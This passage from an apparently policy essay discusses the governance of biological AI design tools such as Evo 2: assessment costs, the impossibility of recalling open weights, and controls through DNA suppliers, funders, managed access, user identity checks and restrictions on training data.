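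An outside assessor could repeat the tests that Evo 2's makers ran. The model is public and the tests produce a number, so two assessors could compare their findings almost as easily as the auditors and engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But the law sets no limit to compare the number with, and a reassuring result for the released model may not hold for a modified one. An assessor also could not responsibly make a dangerous design to find out whether it works. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that even for the biggest developers' models, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective.

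In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues suggest that assessors judge each model's capabilities by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts, instead of testing the model. This seems practical for narrow tools, though it gives up some of the advantage of measurement. If two experts disagree about a tool, a repeat assessment reveals the disagreement but may not show who is right.

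Assessing the tools would also be affordable if someone first shortlisted them. If one assessment takes two experts two weeks at $150 an hour each, it costs $24,000. Assessing all 1,131 tools would then cost about $27 million, and assessing the 57 on the shortlist about $1.4 million.

### Why nobody can recall an open model

None of these methods can undo a mistake after an open release. Anyone who downloads the trained parameters has a complete copy that works without further contact with the laboratory, and the laboratory usually doesn't know everyone who has one. If it deletes the files from its own page, copies remain on other people's computers and perhaps on other websites, and some users may have built new models from them.

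A laboratory that keeps its model on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet can still switch it off. Suppose a model adds one in a million to the yearly chance of the 200-billion-euro catastrophe and stays useful for ten years, and somebody discovers the danger after two. If the laboratory hosts the model and shuts it down then, the expected harm is 200,000 euros a year for two years, or 400,000 euros. If the laboratory has released the parameters, it cannot withdraw them, so the expected harm continues for all ten years and totals 2 million euros.

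The benefits of openness last just as long. A hospital that uses an open model to interpret patients' mutations can keep using it even if the laboratory stops paying for servers. If a model has no plausible harmful use, being able to recall it has no value, and restricting it would only hinder other researchers.

### Controls at suppliers, funders and hosts

A digital design must be physically made before it can infect anyone, and the novice trial suggests that laboratory work remains a serious obstacle. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. A regulator that cannot supervise a thousand model developers can therefore look for another stage of this process with fewer organisations to watch.

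Companies that make DNA to order are the most obvious candidates for oversight. Before filling an order, a supplier can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever model produced the design, including models from foreign developers and models downloaded years ago. A small regulator could test suppliers by placing orders that they should flag, much as the Inspector General tested the IRS with invented charities. Testing 100 suppliers twice a year would take 200 orders, which two or three officials could manage.

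Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found some AI-generated sequences that could pass existing screening software while appearing to preserve harmful structures, which prompted work on better detection. Yassif, who works at NTI, says it has developed a new screening method and a standard for recording what an AI-designed sequence is supposed to do. The record should help suppliers deal with unfamiliar but legitimate orders. It is less likely to stop a dishonest customer, who could falsify it.

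Funders can act before a model exists. A university group normally has to describe its project to get a grant, and the funder could make the money conditional on a risk assessment, pay for the assessment, and require its approval before an open release. The threat of losing a 500,000-euro grant can also deter a laboratory with no revenue, since the loss could end its research. But a funder influences only the groups that want its money. Companies can pay for their own research, and the tools in the RAND Europe search came from 76 countries.

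Managed access means that a developer lets people use a risky model only after checking who they are. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 people, proposes different levels of access for different levels of risk. It includes guidance on rating a tool, deciding which users are legitimate and verifying them. Controlling access also gives the developer a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. But only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through an online interface where the developer can control access.

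In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose checking who uses a model, much as banks must identify their customers. They doubt that filters on a model's answers can work well in biology, because nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do. Checking users does not require that prediction, but it takes time. If 2,000 people a year asked to use a model and each check took half an hour, the checks would take 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time job in a laboratory that may have six people. Feldman and colleagues would involve universities and the companies that host models. A university could vouch for its own scientists, and a host could check a person once for many models.

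Some researchers already restrict access voluntarily. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a defensive use of Evo 2. The researchers keep their code and data private and review each request for them, but anyone can download Evo 2 itself.

Controls could also apply to training data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, compares NTI's framework with a proposal in the journal *Science* for governing biological data. If the holder of a dangerous dataset releases it only to approved researchers, other developers cannot train on it, whether or not any regulator knows they exist. Evo 2's makers chose to exclude data they could have used, and a restriction at the source would also bind developers who would choose differently. Such restrictions would work best for data that scientists have not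 yet collected or published.

Some of the burden of all these controls falls on medicine. RAND's August 2026 list of nine measures includes limits on access to tools, data and the materials for making a weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that some of the same tools and data are behind promising medical advances. The list also includes preparation for epidemics, which RAND presents as a deterrent to attackers. That measure requires nothing of small laboratories and would help against natural outbreaks even if the risk from AI models turned out to be negligible.
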